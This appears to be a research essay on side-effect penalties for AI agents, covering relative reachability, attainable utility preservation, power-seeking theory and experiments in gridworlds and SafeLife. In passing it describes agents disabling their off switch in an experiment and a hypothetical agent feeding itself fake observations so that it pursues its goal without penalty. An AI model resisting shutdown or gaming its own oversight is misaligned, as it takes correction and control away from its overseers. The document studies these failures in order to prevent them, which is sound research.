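A suitable distance could help with air molecules, since an agent would get nearly full credit for reaching a room that differed only in where the air was. But the sum still gives every state equal weight. Suppose the distance between a whole and a broken vase is 2, the distance between a clean and a marked wall is also 2, and moving the vase or its shards adds no distance. The loss for each state that the agent can no longer reach is then $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 0.86, instead of 1. Marking the wall scores 0.43, while breaking the vase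 scores 0.65 under the description with three shelf positions and 0.22 under the one with three places for the shards, so the ranking still reverses.

The distance also brings back the difficulty that Arbital illustrated with atoms and quarks. When Turner presented attainable utility preservation in 2018, he objected that RR could be scaled up only by solving several hard ontological problems, including finding a sensible representation of world states and a perfect distance metric. His objection about the representation applies to both versions of RR, but the one about the metric applies only to the similarity version, since the original formula uses no distance.

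Krakovna's own answer in the 2019 thread was to measure the reachability of sets of states. If the two sets are "any intact state" and "any broken state", an agent can reach both before it breaks the vase and only the second afterwards. The score is 0.5 however finely anyone divides the states inside each set.

The score depends on which sets are included. Adding a third set, "any intact state on the left half of the shelf", raises the score to 2/3, because the agent loses access to two sets out of three. Including every possible set doesn't fix this, because the score then depends on the numbers of intact and broken states. With $k$ intact and $m$ broken states there are $2^{k+m} - 1$ non-empty sets, and the agent loses access to the $2^k - 1$ that contain only intact states. The score is 7/15 for three intact states and one broken state, and 1/15 for one intact state and three broken ones.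 Krakovna therefore required that the sets come from the coarsest reward-compatible representation, which a designer can identify only by knowing what people value. An agent that adopts a new world model would also have to find "any intact state" in it, which is again the problem of ontology identification.

### What the gridworld experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in four small gridworlds: the Box task, the sushi and vase environments, and one in which the agent can disable its off switch. They used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all over the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one.

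On the Box task, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility, which tracks how well the agent could pursue a range of goals, both scored near 1 with every baseline. Unreachability scored 0. In the off-switch environment, with a baseline of doing nothing from the beginning, the agent disabled the switch when RR counted only losses, because staying on keeps more states within reach and those versions of RR don't penalise gains. The agent did not disable the switch when RR counted gains as well.

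These are good reasons to prefer RR to unreachability, but they aren't evidence about invariance, because every measure used the same hand-made states, which recorded things like the positions of the agent and the box. To test Turner's requirement, one would keep the task and the formula fixed, split or merge the states, and check whether the agent still pushes the box to the right.

This question matters more outside gridworlds. Exact RR needs the reachability between all pairs of states, which is a million pairs for a thousand states, and Krakovna and colleagues say that this is intractable in more complex environments. They suggest using representative states instead, perhaps by having the agent learn policies for reaching distinct ones. The method for selecting those states would then set the weights. If it picked many positions of a vase and few of its shards, it would reproduce the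 second row of the table.

On AXRP, Krakovna said she hoped that a suitable description could come from the trained agent itself. A robot that learns household tasks might develop features for objects and their colours in the higher layers of its neural network, and designers could define the penalty over combinations of those features. She had not tried this and did not know how difficult it would be. Such features might well leave out the air molecules, but they could still distinguish many more positions of a whole vase than of a broken one.

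In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) found little literature on how impact measures behave when an agent refines its world model, and proposed testing them in toy worlds where the agent has only an imperfect model. More recent experiments on side effects still take the description as given. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) trained agents to change one state variable at a time, penalizing changes to any of the others. This distance penalty depends on the description much as RR did with the hundred vases. One of their gridworlds has three delicate plants with a separate yes-or-no variable for each, while another has a single variable that counts muddy squares. They scaled the penalty so that each variable could contribute at most a fixed amount, which was 10 for two of their three methods. Under those two methods, trampling one plant adds 10 to the penalty.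 If they had counted trampled plants in a single variable, as they did with the mud, it would have added about 3.3.

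## Penalties on changes in what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals. When Turner introduced the method in 2018, he marked "representation-agnostic" as satisfied in his list of properties.

### Goals as programs

In the 2018 version, a goal is a computer program that takes a history of the agent's actions and observations and returns a score from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if someone has switched the agent off. The attainable utility of a goal $u$, written $Q_u$, is the best score the agent could expect over a fixed number of further steps if it began to pursue $u$.

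To score an action, the agent predicts what happens if it acts and then does nothing until the end of its plan, and what happens if it leaves the action out. The penalty is

$$\sum_u 2^{-\ell(u)} \left| Q_u(\text{action}) - Q_u(\text{inaction}) \right|,$$

where the sum covers all computable goals and $\ell(u)$ is the length of the goal's program in bits. A goal with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and a goal with a 20-bit program about one millionth.

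One of Turner's examples uses four equally weighted goals: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, and the agent is outside it. The agent can knock over a bucket of paint or enter the closet through a one-way door. Spilling the paint rules out only the unpainted floor, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out both being outside and painting the floor, so the penalty is 1/2. Turner divides such penalties by the penalty for making one paperclip, which lets designers set the agent's budget in multiples of that penalty.

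It is understandable that he ticked the box, since no state or object appears in the formula, and the agent's model of the world affects the score only through its predictions of what it will observe. If the agent replaces atoms with quarks in its model but still makes the same predictions, its penalty stays the same. In Arbital's example, by contrast, the penalty on the positions of atoms fell to zero. New physics may change the predictions, and therefore the penalty, but only because the agent now expects its actions to have different consequences.

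### Programming languages and time steps

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose each of two languages can run the other's programs using a translator of at most $b$ bits. The weight of any goal then differs between them by a factor of at most $2^b$, and so does the whole penalty. A translator of 100 bits allows a factor of about $10^{30}$. Theorists often ignore such constants because they matter less as the data grow, but an agent has to get its penalty right on a single action.

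Dividing by the paperclip penalty cancels a change that affects all goals equally, but a new language can also favour some goals over others. In the paint example, suppose "unpainted" has a very short program in the new language, so its weight is 0.7 and the other three goals have weights of 0.1 each. Spilling the paint then scores 0.7 and entering the closet 0.2, which reverses their order.

The score also depends on how finely the agent divides its behaviour into actions. Suppose that opening a door raises the attainable utility of some goal from 0.5 to 0.7, and closing it brings it back to 0.5. The change is zero if opening and closing count as one action, but the changes add up to 0.4 if they count as two. Turner showed that finer steps can only raise the penalty. Dividing by the penalty for making the paperclip doesn't help, because making it remains a single action. He wondered whether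 a measure needs to be independent of step size, but he also listed as an open flaw that he did not know what happens if the agent's ontology has no discrete time steps. That is hard to reconcile with a tick for ontology-invariance.

Defining goals by observations also means that an agent may tamper with its inputs, a problem de Blanc had pointed out for goals in general. Turner described an agent that builds a device to detect which goal the agent is pursuing and show it suitable observations. Every attainable utility in the penalty then stays the same, while the agent pursues its main goal without restraint. He proposed also penalising actions that do not help with the main goal.

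### Impact on people

After talking with Turner in 2019, Shah separated two ideas that the discussion had conflated. Attainable utility theory explains an event's impact on someone as a change in their ability to get what they want. AUP is a method for restraining an agent. Because nobody can write down what people want, AUP substitutes other goals, and it measures the agent's ability to achieve them instead of people's. Turner acknowledged that gaining internet access greatly changes an agent's abilities even when it hardly affects anyone else.

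Turner's 2019 essay on world states defends the theory with thought experiments. In one, a person who has no idea what anything is made of, but can still go about their day, receives a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that it would feel just as important to them as to someone who knows about atoms. In another, a person reads a physics book and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner had been through a crisis like this and remembered being unsure what was a big deal. He argues that a person in this position no longer knows whether anything is worth wanting, and that a theory based on world states would not predict this confusion.

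The bonus example is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows nothing about atoms still knows about money and what it buys, so a measure based on those everyday categories would give the same result. Turner adds in a footnote that the ontology can't be ridiculous, such as one that treats everything as a single state, but that any ontology will do if it can represent what you care about. This is very close to Krakovna's requirement that a representation be reward-compatible. The theory is therefore plausibly invariant in her sense, but it achieves this by using the person's actual values.

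Turner's examples against relative reachability (RR) are stronger. Suppose one choice rotates a huge shell of the universe that nobody can ever visit, and another ruins everything on the planet except what you need to survive. RR treats the rotation as the greater impact, because every state with the shell in its old position is now out of reach. In a more realistic case, one choice leaves part of a wall yellow for longer than the period the discount factor gives weight to, and the other ravages everything around you. Turner argues that, on a reasonable description of states, RR again wrongly treats the yellow wall as the greater impact.

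A calculation with invented numbers supports his point about the shell. Suppose the shell can face two ways, an agent can settle in any of 100 states with either, and each of the 200 combinations has its own random reward between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ such rewards is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the best available reward is close to 1 with the shell in either position. Rotating the shell changes that reward by about 0.01 on average. If ruining the planet leaves just one of the 100 states, the best available reward falls by 0.49 on average. RR, however, counts 100 lost states for the rotation and 99 for the ruin.

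Shah replied that RR could gain the same advantage by describing the world through suitable features, since it would then respond only to those features. A description that leaves out the shell would solve the problem, but someone has to decide that the shell doesn't matter.

### Random goals and the vase

The reason AUP tolerates the rotated shell is that losing some states hardly matters when plenty of others remain. With the vase, this becomes a weakness. Take the earlier room with $k$ intact states and $m$ broken ones, give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and let the agent settle in the best state it can reach. Breaking the vase lowers attainable utility on average by

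$$\frac{k+m}{k+m+1} - \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

| What the description records | Average AU penalty | RR penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One intact state, one broken | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 99 intact states, one broken | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One intact state, 99 broken | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

These figures come from a worked example, not an experiment. The choice of description changes the RR penalty by a factor of 99 and the AU penalty by a factor of nearly 5,000. Dividing by the agent's total attainable utility, as later versions of AUP do, doesn't solve the problem, because the penalties under the three descriptions are then 0.25, 0.495 and 0.0001. If a designer draws only two random rewards, one for "intact" and one for "broken", the penalty is 0.17 under all three descriptions.

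Krakovna also concluded in the 2019 thread that attainable utility, like the version of RR that uses sets of states, is invariant if and only if it is defined over the coarsest reward-compatible representation. For example, if a goal rewards having a vase in the room, and the agent later learns to tell green vases from blue ones, both colours get the same reward and the penalty doesn't change. But if the designer draws random rewards after the agent has learned about colour, green and blue vases will usually get different rewards.

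As with sets of states, a designer must know a good deal about what people value to find that representation. Two of the desired properties on Turner's list, independence of representation and independence of values, therefore conflict, at least for random goals over states.

The coarsest reward-compatible representation might be too coarse. Suppose people value a cracked vase as much as a sound one today, but the cracked one will fall apart tomorrow. The representation merges the two, so the agent can't work out what it will be able to achieve. A designer can safely merge states only if they match in what they lead to as well as in their present value.

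Krakovna expected that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. She suggested choosing a broad sample of things that people care about and relying on generalisation for the rest. She also pointed to a method by Shah and colleagues that infers preferences from how people have already arranged their surroundings. For instance, if a vase in a busy room is unbroken, people have probably taken care to avoid it. Both suggestions use information about human preferences, so neither is value-agnostic.

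### Whether power makes the choice of goals unimportant

Turner hoped that the content of the goals would not matter much, because energy and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. If an agent gains or loses a lot of power, that should affect its ability to achieve even randomly chosen goals. He suggested that a single goal, remaining switched on, might be enough. Krakovna agreed that her objection about air molecules does not apply to this goal, since it isn't random.

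Turner (2022) gives the idea some mathematical support in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proving that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. This helps more with an agent that would take over a data centre than with one that would break the vase, because breaking a vase hardly affects anybody's power. Wei Dai, another contributor to the 2019 thread, saw AUP as aiming only to prevent catastrophic side effects, in which case it would not make an AI safe enough for everyday tasks.

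Power may also depend on how the world is described. A forum user called ofer, whom Turner quotes in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, imagined a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The possible futures then form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, so under independent random rewards the student has equal power in every state. An AUP penalty based on such rewards would, on average, be the same for every action except doing nothing.

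In *MDPs are not subjective*, the version of the essay on his own website, Turner answers that designers fix the states when they build the agent. His example is the game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can end the game. If "game over" were actually a huge number of different states, most reward functions would favour dying at once, because dying would lead to so many possible endings. But whether the agent's inputs distinguish those endings is a factual question, and in Pac-Man they don't.

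This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict how a particular agent will behave, but it does not restore invariance. Turner's requirement compares agents that describe the same world differently, and he accepts that different encodings can produce different amounts of power. In the discussion under the essay, he agreed that adding a complete record of actions to the state removes the tendency to seek power under most reward functions. He added that the goals people give to agents have more structure than random ones, and suggested favouring simple goals. The 2018 formula already favours them, since short programs will mostly ignore the blog, but which goals count as simple depends on the programming language.

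Turner had raised a similar objection to empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future observations. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls it "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". The corresponding passage in Turner's thesis objects instead to empowerment's sensitivity to the choice of time horizon.

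### Experiments

*Conservative Agency* replaced programs over histories with rewards over states, which made the penalty practical to calculate. Turner and colleagues usually used 30 auxiliary goals, each defined by drawing a random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, and had the agent learn how well it could do at each goal. They tested it in five gridworlds. Three resembled the box, vase and off-switch environments that Krakovna and colleagues used. In one of the other two, the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, and in the other it had to leave alone a pallet on its way to someone.

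The full version of AUP passed all five tests. A simpler version, which compared outcomes only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test. The original RR failed the off-switch and vase tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains. AUP includes RR as a special case, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state. AUP's better results are therefore evidence for using its baseline and penalising gains, not for replacing states with goals.

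In the box test, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others. But the description also helped, because a box can stand in several places in the open but in only one once it is stuck in the corner. This gridworld therefore resembles the second row of the table, where random rewards give a large penalty.

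In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red ones. The side-effect score, which the agent never saw, measured how much the agent had disturbed the green patterns.

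Random rewards for individual states would have been far too hard to learn here, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward produced by an encoder, a neural network that compressed each game screen into one number. They trained the encoder on what the agent saw during 100,000 steps of random exploration. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could maximise that number, then trained on its task with the penalty.

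The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without a penalty. AUP reduced side effects to 28 per cent of PPO's level on the easiest building task, 63 per cent on one with more green cells and 39 per cent on one where new cells appeared at random, but only to 75 per cent on the removal task. A plain penalty for changing cells from their starting values caused fewer side effects than AUP on the removal task and on the building task with more green cells, but it earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

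Turner and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. This comes close to isolating the effect of representation, because the task, the penalty formula and the agent's own view of the game stayed the same. On the easiest task, the agent trained with the random sum caused about as many side effects as DQN, another standard algorithm without a penalty. On the removal task, it did no better than PPO. It did well only on the task where new cells appeared at random, causing 52 per cent of PPO's side effects.

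The researchers also compared encoders that produced 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, which were combined into a reward using random weights. In most settings, larger encodings led to more side effects. But when every episode took place in a new level, AUP with an encoding of 16 numbers could reduce side effects substantially without losing reward. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers given the gridworld results.

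Not all of these differences count against invariance. Larger encodings produced rewards that were harder to learn, so some of the penalties were probably poor estimates. Even the worst AUP setting in this comparison caused fewer side effects than PPO, however many levels they trained on. But changing the encoder can remove most of the benefit, so an agent's designers can't assume that any reasonable encoding will do.

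In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said that in 2019 he did not formally understand why random goals worked, and that he began his research on power to find out. By 2021 he was less hopeful about using impact penalties to restrain a very powerful AI. He expected competing firms to keep raising the amount of impact they allowed, even with a perfect measure.

Later researchers have built AUP into larger systems. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends it to agents that see only part of their environment by basing the penalty on their beliefs. That design has five separate objectives, including low impact, truthfulness and preserving access to the off switch, with the task reward ranked last. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from chosen evaluators, which may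 be smaller language models. Splitting a state changes this penalty only if it changes the evaluators' scores, so invariance depends on choosing evaluators that ignore irrelevant details, and designers have to decide which details those are.
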